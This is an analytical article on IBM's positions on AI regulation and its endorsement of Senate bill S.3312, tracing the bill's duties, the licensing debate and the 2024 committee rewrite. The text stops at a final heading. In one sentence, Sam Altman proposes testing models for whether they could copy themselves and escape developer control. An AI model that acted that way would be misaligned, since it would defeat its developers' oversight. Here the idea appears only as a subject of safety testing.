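# IBM's support for the Thune–Klobuchar AI accountability bill (S.3312)

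## What IBM wanted from AI law before the bill

The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S.3312) was a Senate bill that would have set duties for AI systems based on their use. John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members of the Senate Commerce Committee on 15 November 2023. Thune's office announced it the same day in *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023). IBM endorsed the bill that month. The committee approved a rewritten version in July 2024, but the bill never became law.

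A Senate bill goes first to the committee that covers its subject, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text and vote to report it, meaning to send it back to the full Senate. The bill then waits for a floor vote, the timing of which the majority leader largely controls. If it passes, it still needs approval from the House and the president. A bill lapses if it has not completed these steps by the end of the two-year Congress. S.3312 got as far as the committee's report, which U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) dates to 18 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended.

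When Thune and Klobuchar filed the bill, IBM had been asking for a law of this general kind for almost four years.

### The 2020 paper

IBM wanted what it called "precision regulation", meaning rules that govern particular uses of AI in proportion to their risk, rather than the technology itself. *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI* (Hagemann and Leclerc, 2020) set out the idea on 21 January 2020. Hagemann and Leclerc ran the IBM Policy Lab, the company's policy group, from Washington and Brussels. IBM later reposted the paper with small wording changes (IBM, 2023).

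Hagemann and Leclerc argued that no single set of rules could fit every industry that uses AI, so they proposed that companies first assess each system's potential for harm. The assessment would consider the system's intended use, how much it decides without a person, and how heavily the end user relies on the result. A low-risk system would need only a cursory check. For a high-risk system, the company would carry out and document a detailed assessment, keep it for a minimum period and have it ready for auditors.

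IBM wanted a company's duties to depend on its role. "Providers" contribute research, tools and programming interfaces, while "owners" train, operate or own the models in commercial use. (S.3312 would later make a somewhat different distinction, between developers and deployers.) Providers and owners would both appoint a senior official for AI ethics. They would tell people what a system was for, but would not have to disclose source code or trade secrets. If a system made decisions with serious consequences for individuals, they would have to be able to explain its conclusions, which meant keeping records of the training data. They would also test for bias before and after a sale.

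The two authors wanted very little new law on bias testing. They wrote that governments could get companies to test well "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", by relying on agreed definitions and global standards. They suggested safe harbours, or partial protection from liability, for companies that certified their compliance with such standards. Precision regulation, as proposed in 2020, thus combined compulsory disclosure with incentives for good conduct.

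Hagemann and Leclerc looked to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for the American standards. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and does not police companies. The same year, Christopher Padilla, head of government affairs at IBM, backed a House bill partly because it would create "a risk assessment framework through NIST". Congress enacted a version of that bill in January 2021, and NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. S.3312 would build on this voluntary guidance, which sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

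IBM took the same position in Europe. In response to the European Union's draft AI Act, IBM (2021) asked for rules on high-risk uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, and proposed identifying those uses by how severe and likely certain serious harms were.

### The requests to Congress in 2023

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. It heard from three witnesses: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. According to the rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023), Klobuchar asked about false election information and payment for local news. She put no question to Montgomery, so the hearing is poor evidence that IBM's testimony shaped her bill.

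In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which a mechanic can use to assemble a desk or an airplane. The rules for each product depend mainly on what it is for. She then made four requests.

IBM wanted Congress to grade its rules by risk, so that a chatbot recommending restaurants would face lighter rules than a system supporting decisions on credit, housing or employment. It also wanted Congress to specify which uses are inherently high-risk. This was a change from 2020, when Hagemann and Leclerc left the initial sorting of uses by risk to each company. Montgomery wanted a common definition so that a developer could know in advance which requirements would apply.

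Montgomery's third request was that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can turn to a human instead. She added that the law should make developers disclose technical information about how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on. That duty is in slight tension with the wrench comparison, since it would apply to a model however it is used.

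Finally, IBM asked Congress to require impact assessments for higher-risk uses. Companies would have to show how their systems performed in tests for bias, consider other effects on the public, and attest that they had done this work. Organisations deploying the riskiest systems would keep monitoring and retesting them. In 2020 IBM had instead hoped to encourage such testing through standards and safe harbours.

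Montgomery's follow-up answers to senators, dated 5 June, contain a longer list, including some additions that matter a good deal to companies. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) asked for a federal law that would override state laws on similar concerns, be enforced by expert agencies, and include no private right of action, meaning that individuals could not sue under it. At the hearing she had sounded more open to such suits. When the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, remarked that the duty of care she favoured fitted the idea of a private right of action, she answered "that's exactly right". The written answer is the more reliable guide to IBM's policy. The June list is also narrower on disclosure. It mentions only consumer-facing uses and leaves out the technical information from developers, although the bullet-point summary may have dropped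 that detail.

Montgomery wrote that existing common law could settle most questions of liability for AI, and that Congress should not extend to AI the immunity that Section 230, a 1996 law, gives online platforms for what their users post.

### The dispute over licensing

At the same hearing, Altman instead proposed a new agency that would license AI development above some threshold of capability and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as tests of whether it could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent auditors would check the results. Asked where the threshold should lie, he said computing power would be the easiest measure but he preferred capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Marcus also wanted an agency, with a safety review before wide release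 like the one the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs.

Montgomery did not take a firm position on an AI agency or licensing. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed an agency for AI, she said "I don't think so", arguing that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. Asked whether these tools needed a licence, she said "Some of them potentially, yes." When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialised, nimble agency, she replied "Oh, absolutely".

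By October 2023, IBM opposed licensing AI. "We should not create a licensing regime for AI," wrote Arvind Krishna, the company's chief executive, in Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023). He argued that licences raise the cost of entering the market, which small companies and open-source developers can least afford, and so protect the few companies already ahead. He called this a form of regulatory capture, in which rules serve the firms they should restrain. Krishna also pointed to semiconductors, where governments regulate the use of chips but have never licensed their invention.

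Open-source AI is central to this case. Its developers publish their models for anyone to download, run and alter, so a licence is hard to apply because no agency can recall copies already in circulation. Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems* quotes a post by Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab, who argued that licensing and rules on the technology itself would constrain open innovation and limit competition. In December 2023, three weeks after Thune and Klobuchar filed their bill, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance to promote open development. O'Brien (2023) reported the launch as a split with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and observed that technology companies calling for regulation were also lobbying hard for rules that would favour them.

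Marcus shared IBM's worry about regulatory capture and listed it among the dangers of the agency he was proposing. But Altman had told the senators that he wanted to exempt smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects from licensing, and a high threshold would have done that, at least at first. IBM's objection is therefore strongest against a broad licensing scheme, or one whose threshold regulators lower over time or open models eventually reach. Krishna's comparison with chips is weaker than he made it look. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, and it uses performance to decide which chips are covered, much as Altman would have done for models.

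### What IBM sells

IBM's AI customers are organisations. Montgomery (2023), in *Why AI?*, said IBM supplied technology such as AI to more than 4,000 governments and corporations. In her testimony she described clients using this technology to run supply chains, modernise electricity grids and protect financial networks from fraud. A week before the hearing, IBM had announced watsonx, a platform on which businesses build and manage AI models. IBM had no mass-market chatbot comparable to ChatGPT.

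Rules on how AI is used suit IBM in several ways. Much of the legal work falls on the organisation that puts a system to use, which is often IBM's customer. Many of the uses Montgomery described, such as planning deliveries, would probably count as low-risk and stay nearly free of regulation. IBM also sells the tools that customers need if they must document and monitor their systems, and Krishna's essay against licensing ends by describing how watsonx handles governance from data collection to monitoring. Opposing licensing also fits IBM's business, because it has owned Red Hat, a large open-source software company, since 2019 and offers clients open models from other developers alongside its own.

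All of that is inferred from IBM's business. Its executives gave other reasons, chiefly that customers will not buy AI they do not trust. But Krishna came close to making the point about exposure in *IBM CEO*, an October 2023 interview with POLITICO. He wanted developers to answer in court for flaws that cause real harm, and deployers to answer for misuse. He said IBM would face some legal risk under such rules, but that the risk would be limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 were open to a much wider range of users.

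IBM's proposals did not fit its commercial interests perfectly. Banks, employers and power companies are among the customers most likely to use AI in high-risk ways, so strict rules on uses could reduce IBM's sales or require it to do more for each client. IBM also asked for compulsory impact assessments and liability for developers, which a company seeking only the lightest burden would have had little reason to do.

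### General-purpose models

Two senators at the May hearing doubted that rules based on use could work for a model that can do almost anything. Mazie Hirono pointed out that a person can ask the same tool for a joke or for material for an election fraud, and she did not see how a regulator could tell these uses apart beforehand. Booker questioned whether the high-risk uses could all be listed, telling Montgomery, "We don't know all of them." If they were right, precision regulation would leave users responsible for the dangers of a general-purpose model and place few duties on the company that built it and knew most about it.

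Montgomery and her colleagues Francesca Rossi and Joshua New addressed the problem in IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*. A foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many tasks. The three accepted that such models can bring new risks, including hallucination (the production of false but plausible statements). They still held that rules should be based on risk and context and focus on deployers. They also asked for more transparency, flexible approaches, different treatment for different business models, and careful study of emerging risks. In her testimony, Montgomery had called it a "serious error" to regulate generative AI apart from its applications. She argued that rules tied to uses still apply when the technology changes and hold those who cause harm to account.

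This partly answers Booker, because lawmakers can add a use to the list once they understand it. It answers Hirono less well. A bank that scores loan applications with AI is a deployer that a regulator can find, and it can carry out an impact assessment, but a swindler using a chatbot won't do one. The useful safeguards against the swindler are the ones the developer builds and tests before release. For those, IBM wanted the law to require disclosure and impose liability after the fact, while Altman and Marcus wanted someone outside the company to approve the model before release.

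## November 2023: what the bill required and what IBM endorsed

The bill that Thune and Klobuchar filed on 15 November 2023 mostly attached duties to particular uses of AI and required no licence to build or release an AI system. The duties fell mainly on the deployer, the organisation that uses or operates a system. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023) contains the full text. Under the bill's first part, on research, NIST would study how to mark the origin of online content and how to detect anomalous behaviour in AI systems. The second part, on accountability, contained the duties for companies.

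### Duties for each kind of system

The lightest duty concerned generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, sound or images. Section 202 would have required a website or app to tell users, clearly and in advance, that it was showing them content from these systems. The duty applied if the platform's owner exceeded any of three limits: 500 employees, $50 million in average annual receipts or personal data on a million people. The Commerce Department could have acted against a platform that ignored a warning for 15 days, but the section on penalties mentions only deployers of high-impact and critical-impact systems, so it is unclear what the platform would have paid.

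The bill defined a high-impact AI system as one "specifically developed" to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The system also had to pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. Section 203 required the deployer to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before using the system and every year afterwards. The report had to describe the system's purpose, the data it takes in, the deployer's tests and how the deployer would monitor the results. If the purpose or type of data changed, the deployer had to submit a new report.

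The bill defined "significant risk" narrowly, as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-duration risk of harm. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) that this would leave out unlikely but very harmful disasters, such as the failure of a system that runs a power grid.

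The bill set its strictest rules for critical-impact AI systems, meaning those used, or intended for use, in decisions about criminal justice, the running of critical infrastructure, or the collection of biometric data without consent, where they posed a significant risk to rights or safety. The duties applied only to non-government deployers, so a police force running its own facial recognition would not have had to do the assessment required of a private company running the same system.

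Section 206 of the bill required the deployer of a critical-impact system to assess it at least 30 days before making it publicly available, and at least every two years afterward. The assessment covered four areas that correspond closely to NIST's govern, map, measure and manage functions. The deployer then had 90 days to send Commerce a report on the assessment, so the report could arrive up to two months after the release. Section 206(a)(4) also barred Commerce from blocking a release because of the report's contents.

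Section 207 added certification. Commerce would appoint an advisory committee of up to 15 members and, within a year of enactment, draw up a three-year plan for certifying critical-impact systems. After sending the plan to the committee and to Congress, it could issue standards for testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). Deployers would certify their own compliance with these standards. They could not sign a certificate if reasonable care would have shown them that it was false. If they later found a fault, they would have to notify Commerce, fix the fault and report what they had done.

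The press release from Senator John Thune's office gave the length of the plan as five years, as did Axios (2023) and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The bill's text has three years, as does *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023), by the law firm DLA Piper. Five years may be left over from an earlier draft, since the version Axios (2023) described in July had a five-year plan. The release also described the advisory committee as made up of industry stakeholders, but the text required seats for universities and consumer representatives too.

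Section 208 allowed a civil penalty of up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction behind it, whichever was greater. Commerce could also bar a company from deploying a critical-impact system if the violation was intentional.

### A bank that uses an IBM model

Suppose a bank licenses a credit-scoring model from IBM, runs it on its own computers and uses it to accept or reject mortgage applicants. If the model poses a significant risk as the bill defines it, the model is a high-impact system, the bank is its deployer and IBM is its developer.

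The bank would file the transparency report before using the model and again each year. It would have to name IBM's model as a third-party system and consider the best practices in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. If it later used the model for credit cards as well as mortgages, it would probably have to update the report. It would not have to perform the full risk assessment or certify anything, because those duties applied only to critical-impact systems.

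IBM would owe its information to the bank and not to Commerce. It would have to provide what the bank reasonably needed in order to comply, including:

- an overview of the training data, covering its size and sources and any copyrighted or personal data in it
- the model's size, architecture and types of input and output
- the capabilities, limitations and risks that IBM knew of when it developed the model
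- guidelines for use, with lists of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses and users.

IBM's position is less clear if it supplied a general-purpose model that the bank adapted to credit scoring. IBM could argue that it had not "specifically developed" anything for lending decisions. But the list of developer duties refers repeatedly to a "baseline" system, which suggests the drafters had underlying models in mind.

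If the bank failed to file its report, Commerce would first order it to do so and could seek a penalty only after 15 days. The maximum penalty would be $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. It would be $4 million for a violation based on a $2 million mortgage, and $300,000 for one based on a $100,000 mortgage. A missing report may not involve an identifiable transaction, so the Future of Life Institute expected the $300,000 limit to apply often. Even after an intentional violation, the bank could have kept using its credit model, because the deployment ban covered only critical-impact systems.

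IBM, as the developer, would have faced no penalty under section 208 because the clause names only deployers. DLA Piper, however, read the bill as allowing enforcement against developers of high-impact systems. If IBM did not cooperate, the bank's practical remedy would probably have been its contract with IBM.

If IBM instead runs the model on its own servers and sends the bank a score for each applicant, IBM is a deployer, because it operates the system for others to use. It would then have to file reports with Commerce and could face the penalties. The bank might also be a deployer, since it uses the scores to decide on loans, or it might count only as an end user, a term the bill did not define.

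IBM would also cease to be the developer, because the definition excludes any organisation that deploys the system. Read literally, this means that if IBM ran the model for a bank in Ohio and licensed the same model to a bank in Texas, the Texas bank could not use the bill to demand documentation from IBM. The Future of Life Institute wanted the exclusion deleted, arguing that it would free companies that both build and deploy a system from any obligation. That overstates the problem, since such a company would still have to submit a deployer's reports, though it would not have to give documentation to customers like the Texas bank.

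### IBM's statement and the other endorsements

Gary Cohn, IBM's vice chairman, gave the company's endorsement in a sheet of supporting statements from Sen. John Thune's office, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. He predicted that the bill would promote US leadership in innovative AI, protect consumers and citizens, and "ensure a level playing field ...". He said it "takes a balanced approach to promoting innovation while establishing needed guardrails". He applauded the six sponsors for their bipartisan leadership and said that IBM "supports their thoughtful and practical proposal for regulating AI". He did not name any particular provision or ask for changes.

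The phrase "risk-based approach" on the same sheet comes from Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group. ChannelDrive's *IBM CEO Welcomes US Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* reported that Krishna also advocated a "risk-based approach" when he welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI about two weeks earlier. He was speaking of AI regulation in general.

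IBM had praised Thune's plans four months before he filed the bill. When Axios obtained the draft in July, Montgomery thanked him for his leadership on "smart, targeted AI legislation" and singled out his focus on accountability and transparency. Thune was still circulating the draft quietly at the time, so IBM had probably discussed it with his office, though her comment is not evidence that IBM helped write it.

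IBM was the only AI company on Thune's sheet. Two fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the bill balanced the use of AI with consumer protection. China Tech Threat, a group that campaigns against Chinese technology, praised the committee's work more than the bill itself. The Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, separately urged lawmakers to support what it considered a narrowly targeted approach.

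BSA (2023), a trade association for business software companies, welcomed the bill as a sign of growing agreement that both developers and deployers of AI should assess high-risk systems, but the introduced text required assessments only from deployers. BSA's 2026 member list includes IBM.

Oxman supported the bill but asked lawmakers to base the high-risk categories on how people use AI, not on the sector they work in. Under a sector-based rule, software that schedules holidays at a power company could be subject to the same requirements as software that controls the grid. The introduced text largely avoided this by requiring a significant effect on the "direct management and operation" of infrastructure. But Thune described the bill as covering significant decisions in "particularly high-risk sectors", and later drafting could have moved it closer to a sector-based rule. IBM's own idea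 of precision regulation suggests that it would agree with Oxman.

### How far the bill met IBM's requests

The table compares the bill with the main requests that Montgomery and Krishna made in 2023.

| IBM's request | Introduced text | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Grade rules by risk and list the high-risk uses | Two tiers, each with a list of uses | Close |
| No licensing of AI | No licence, and no power to block a release after reviewing an assessment | Close |
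| No private right of action | None; Commerce and the Attorney General enforce | Close |
| Tell people when they are dealing with AI and whether they can turn to a human | Notice of generative AI on large platforms; nothing on human alternatives | Partial |
| Make developers disclose technical information | Disclosure to deployers under a contract or licence | Partial |
| Impact assessments, including tests for bias, for higher-risk uses | Full assessments for critical-impact systems only | Partial |
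| Hold developers liable for harm | No new liability; penalties for deployers only | None |
| Override state AI laws | No provision | None |

The bill differed most clearly from IBM's requests on credit, housing and employment. Montgomery (2023) gave the Senate these as examples of uses that needed stricter rules and impact assessments. S.3312 required a transparency report describing the deployer's testing, but it did not separately require testing for bias. The July draft was closer to her request because, according to Axios, it required companies to certify high-impact systems under their own impact assessments. The sponsors had therefore eased the rules for these uses by November, and IBM praised both versions.

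Krishna had written that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm. S.3312 did not give developers immunity or give victims a new claim against them. The lack of a new claim conflicts less with IBM's position than it appears to, because Montgomery had told senators that existing common law could settle most such questions.

The bill may have gone further than IBM had offered on copyrighted training data. Asked about artists whose work developers use for training, Montgomery (2023) called for training on lawfully accessed data and pointed to tools that let copyright holders keep their work from being collected. The bill would have required IBM to tell a customer, such as a bank, about copyrighted material in its training data. IBM could still have withheld trade secrets, a protection it had also supported in its 2020 paper.

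The bill gave companies less than IBM wanted mainly on state law. R Street's *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?* noted that industry groups were already asking Congress to override the growing number of state and local AI rules, and that the bill did not do so. IBM still endorsed it. Where the bill otherwise differed from IBM's stated positions, it mostly placed fewer duties on companies than IBM had said it would accept. IBM's support is therefore better evidence that it liked the bill's structure than that it wanted rules as strict as its testimony suggested.

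### Open source and the "level playing field"

The introduced text does not use the term "open source", although Cohn made open source part of his case for the bill. The best argument for his claim is that the bill set no conditions for releasing a model. Volunteers could publish one without asking an agency, paying a fee or passing a test. A bank would have to send Commerce the same report whether it used that model or a proprietary one. Under the licensing Altman had proposed, a powerful open model might have needed approval before release.

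The developer's duty to inform deployers fits the claim less well. It applied only where "a contract or license" bound the developer to supply the deployer. IBM negotiates contracts with its clients and could include the cost of the paperwork in its price. Open-source developers use standard licences that anyone can accept by downloading the software, often without the developer's knowledge. If such a licence counted, volunteers could have to provide documentation to banks they had never heard of. If it did not, a bank that chose an open model would have no right to the information a commercial supplier had to give it, which might push the bank towards the commercial supplier.

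R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, also argued that it is hard to tell who would be responsible for complying when many people change an open-source system over time. Large companies that publish open models, such as IBM, could manage these duties more easily than small projects. The bill had no penalties for developers, which would have eased the burden but would not have given the bank its documents. Cohn's claim therefore holds for releasing models but is doubtful for using them in high-impact systems.

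### The dispute over self-certification

The Future of Life Institute considered the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but thought it too weak to prevent catastrophic harm. It objected mainly that companies would be "grading their own homework", since nobody outside the company would check that a critical-impact system met the standards. It wanted independent assessment, duties for developers, and power for the Commerce Department to block the release of a system that posed an unacceptable risk. It also wanted the bill to treat every general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4 as critical-impact, because nobody can list in advance all the uses of such a system. The institute calculated that the $300,000 penalty came to 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue.

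In July, Thune's office had told Axios that self-certification would create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and allow more innovation than licensing would. In a floor speech that Sen. John Thune's office (2023) published on 28 November, Thune said that light regulation had helped the American internet industry grow, and that the bill would not rush the country into rules before Congress knew which aspects of AI needed them. He called the bill the right place to begin and expected more AI bills to follow.

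The argument about bottlenecks is a good one against licensing, but it does not rule out independent checks, because an outside auditor can examine a system already in use without delaying its release. Self-certification can also be effective. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, under a law whose wording S.3312 follows closely in places, but the car safety regulator also buys vehicles and tests them. S.3312 gave Commerce no testing programme, so it would have to rely on companies' reports, which could leave out trade secrets and confidential business information.

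Other critics thought the bill did too much. R Street quoted an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, who said Congress was "jumping the gun" by setting standards before it understood what different sectors needed. She also thought the critical-impact rules borrowed a method from defence and would cover far too much in other sectors. Commerce would have had to finish its plan, consult the advisory committee and take public comment before setting the first standard, which partly addresses her criticism. R Street preferred the bill to licensing, but worried that Commerce might add certification requirements until they amounted to a licence.

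John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, argued in February 2024 that self-certification by companies would not be enough in the long run. In *Hickenlooper Proposes AI Auditing Standards, Calls for Protecting Consumer Data, Increasing Transparency* (2024), his office set out his plan to certify outside auditors, who would verify that generative AI systems complied with federal law. Such audits had some precedent in IBM's position, because Hagemann and Leclerc had proposed in 2020 that companies keep their assessments of high-risk systems ready for auditors.

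## 2024: how the committee rewrote the bill and how it lapsed

The Senate Commerce Committee took up S.3312 on 31 July 2024, just before the August recess, as part of a 33-bill agenda. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024) counts ten AI measures among those the committee approved. Eight would have promoted research, education or voluntary standards. The other two, S.3312 and the Take It Down Act on fake intimate images, would have put legal duties on companies. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) says only the Take It Down Act would have changed substantive law, but that overlooks the reports, certificates and penalties in S.3312.

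Thune and Klobuchar proposed a complete replacement for their own text. The committee approved the bill, as amended, by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and the clerk records no names, so the result doesn't show how many senators were in favour.

### Cruz's objection and the replies

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican, opened by warning that the committee was following Europe into "heavy-handed AI regulation". In the recording that Forbes published, he argued that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and applaud the result. He said the rules protect large companies from competition and hold back American firms while China catches up. He wanted AI legislation to be "incremental and targeted".

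Krishna had made much the same argument about regulatory capture against licensing nine months earlier, but Cruz applied it to a set of bills that included one IBM had endorsed. Cruz named no company, and his description fits IBM only in part. IBM had applauded the bill, but it argued for regulation by citing uses such as lending and hiring, not the catastrophes Cruz mocked.

When the committee reached S.3312, Cruz pointed out that it was the only AI bill on the agenda with mandatory standards and certification. His amendment, Cruz 15, would have limited enforcement to critical-impact systems. He said the high-impact tier would cover local banks, hospitals and colleges, which federal agencies already regulate heavily, and that another regulator at the Commerce Department would raise prices for their customers. He also feared that the Biden administration would use the bill to censor speech.

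Thune replied that the bill already excluded deployers who faced similar regulation elsewhere, under provisions he had worked on with Cruz. He said everyone else in the high-impact tier would file a transparency report, without handing over data or sensitive information. He denied that the bill owed anything to Biden's executive order on AI. He called the bill a "light-touch" alternative that would give companies more certainty, since executive orders "come and go with every administration". Klobuchar added that the bill was narrowly tailored and had broad support in both parties. Cruz's amendment failed on a voice vote.

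Thune's answer was a good one for banks and hospitals. It was weaker for ordinary employers that screen job applicants and landlords that screen tenants. Federal agencies do not generally supervise how those firms manage risk, so the bill would have given them a new duty. But hiring and housing were among the uses where IBM had asked Congress for stricter rules, so Cruz 15 would have left the bill unenforceable on some of IBM's own examples.

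The only other amendment called up on S.3312 had little to do with the bill. Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, wanted to stop the Federal Communications Commission from regulating political speech. The commission was then preparing a rule on AI in political advertisements. Klobuchar objected that this was the wrong moment to weaken regulators, and mentioned a robocall that had imitated Biden's voice to tell people not to vote. The amendment failed by 14 votes to 12.

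Cruz's attempt to repeal Biden's order, which Axios highlighted in its report on the session, was an amendment to a different bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. Several of his other amendments to that bill succeeded, according to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter.

At the end of the session, Cruz said he had let several bills go through on voice votes to keep things moving, but would not support "a number of them" on the floor until their sponsors had done more work. He did not name them. FGS Global, a consultancy, took him to mean the AI bills generally. He very probably meant to include S.3312, since he had just told the committee that he and the bill's sponsors could not agree on its scope.

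### Where the committee text asked less of companies

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), the version reported to the Senate, shows the introduced text struck through, followed by the committee's text.

Thune's exclusion is in section 203(c). Commerce had to treat a developer or deployer of a high-impact system as complying with the whole section if it maintained risk-management policies that followed the rules or supervisory guidance of a relevant federal agency. The introduced text had only required Commerce to remove duplicate requirements. The new clause was generous because it did not require the other agency's rules to mention AI or cover the same subjects as the transparency report.

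The committee also shortened the list of critical infrastructure. The introduced text covered all critical infrastructure and space systems, while the committee text covered only transport, energy, electricity, communications, manufacturing, and water and hazardous materials. The Department of Homeland Security also counts financial services, healthcare and food as critical, so an AI system running a payments network would no longer have been in the strictest tier. Under the committee text, an AI system also had to concern "an operational component" of the infrastructure, which should have excluded software, such as a holiday scheduler, that a sector-based rule might cover.

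The committee text would have required notices about generative AI only on sites and apps that mainly host their users' own posts, such as social networks. It no longer covered search engines or most other websites, but it also dropped the size limits, so a small hobby forum that used generative AI would have had to display a notice. The summary that Thune's office issued that day still referred to "large internet platforms" and repeated the mistaken five-year figure for the certification plan. Thune's office seems to have reused the 2023 summary, so the document is a poor guide to what the committee approved.

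The committee's change to the definition of a high-impact system could have mattered more than any of these. In the introduced text, a system qualified if it posed a significant risk to constitutional rights or to safety. In the committee text, it had to pose a significant risk to safety or be used in a manner that "violates" rights under the Constitution or federal law. A credit model rarely endangers anyone's safety, so under a literal reading, a lender would have had to report to Commerce only if it was already using its model illegally, and no lender would volunteer that. Thune and Cruz did not read the bill this way, since both described banks' ordinary systems as covered, and Commerce might also have read it more loosely. The change may have been a drafting slip, but a company that did not want to file could still have argued that the text did not require it to.

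The committee also removed some wording on bias. The introduced text listed "fair with harmful bias managed" among the qualities of trustworthy AI that a critical-impact assessment had to address. The committee replaced this with respect for constitutional rights and compliance with federal law. Federal law already forbids discrimination in lending, housing and employment, so the bill still covered some bias. But the change moved the bill further from what Montgomery had asked Congress to do, which was to make companies test for bias.

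### Where it asked more

The committee text loosened the definition of "significant risk", which had required a combination of factors. The new definition required only the risk of one of several kinds of serious harm, or a high probability of substantial harm. This addressed the Future of Life Institute's objection about unlikely disasters.

The committee made the transparency reports for high-impact systems much longer, requiring them to cover the same four areas as the assessment of a critical-impact system. This was more than the "basic transparency" Thune called it. The change brought the bill closer to the impact assessments IBM had wanted for lending and hiring, although deployers would have had to describe their methods without having to meet a set standard.

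Several changes affected companies that supply AI. The table gives the main ones, along with the new powers for the Commerce Department.

| Subject | Introduced text | Committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a deployer | Whoever uses or operates the system, except a mere end user | Also whoever substantially modifies it or trains it on new data |
| A company that both develops and deploys | Counts only as a deployer | Owes both sets of duties (section 209) |
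| What a developer tells a deployer about risks | Known risks | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks, with recommended safeguards |
| Copyrighted training data | An overview | Also any steps taken to remove it |
| Investigations | No express power | Commerce may investigate, including after a report from a third party (section 208(f)) |
| Maximum penalty | $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever is greater |
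| Ban after an intentional violation | Critical-impact systems | High-impact systems too |

Section 209 was untidy because the definition of a developer still excluded any organisation that deployed the same system, so on a strict reading no company could be both the developer and the deployer of a system. But the section's purpose is clear enough, and it dealt with the Future of Life Institute's complaint about that exclusion.

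The committee text would also have given government departments more work. The introduced text let an agency refuse NIST's recommendations for overseeing high-impact AI if it gave reasons, whereas the committee text named 14 departments and required each to write an oversight plan that followed NIST's guidelines. This gave some basis to Cruz's worry about layers of regulators, although section 203(c) relieved many companies of the extra paperwork.

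Companies would still have certified their own critical-impact systems, and Commerce still could not have blocked a release because of an assessment's findings. The committee added a requirement that the certification plan include "a mechanism for determining compliance" with the standards. Commerce might have used that to bring in outside checks, which Hickenlooper wanted, but the bill did not require it to.

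### What the changes meant for the bank and for IBM

A bank that used an IBM model to decide on mortgages would probably have filed nothing under the committee text. It could have relied on section 203(c) if it followed the 2011 guidance on managing model risk from the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator.

This might have reduced IBM's duties too. The bill required a developer to supply the information "reasonably necessary" for the deployer's report, and a bank that owed no report would have had little basis for claiming it needed any. The bank would have had to get documentation through its contract with IBM, as banks already did.

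A mortgage lender outside that kind of supervision would have had to write the longer report, and it could have lost the use of the model for an intentional violation. Its maximum fine would no longer have depended on the size of a mortgage. For an AI product worth $1 million, the maximum would have been $2 million.

For this lender, IBM's own position would have changed in three ways:

- If IBM retrained the model on the lender's past loans, IBM would have become a deployer, even if the lender ran the model on its own computers.
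- If IBM ran the same model for one customer and licensed it to another, section 209 would have given the second customer a claim to IBM's documentation.
- IBM could no longer have argued that a general-purpose model was not "specifically developed" for lending, because the committee text asked what the system was "specifically deployed" to do.

The penalty clause still named only deployers, but IBM would have been a deployer more often and therefore exposed to penalties more often. The committee text favoured IBM's most heavily regulated customers while requiring rather more of IBM.

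IBM has made no known public statement on the committee text, so whether it liked the trade is unknown. Cohn's endorsement, in the sheet from Senator John Thune's office, refers to the "Act of 2023" and therefore concerns the introduced text. The trade association BSA, of which IBM is a member, welcomed the committee's plan to consider AI bills. But BSA's *Committee Action on AI Builds on Efforts to Date* singles out bills that would encourage research and development, and it does not establish IBM's view of S.3312.

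### Why S.3312 lapsed and the Take It Down Act passed the Senate

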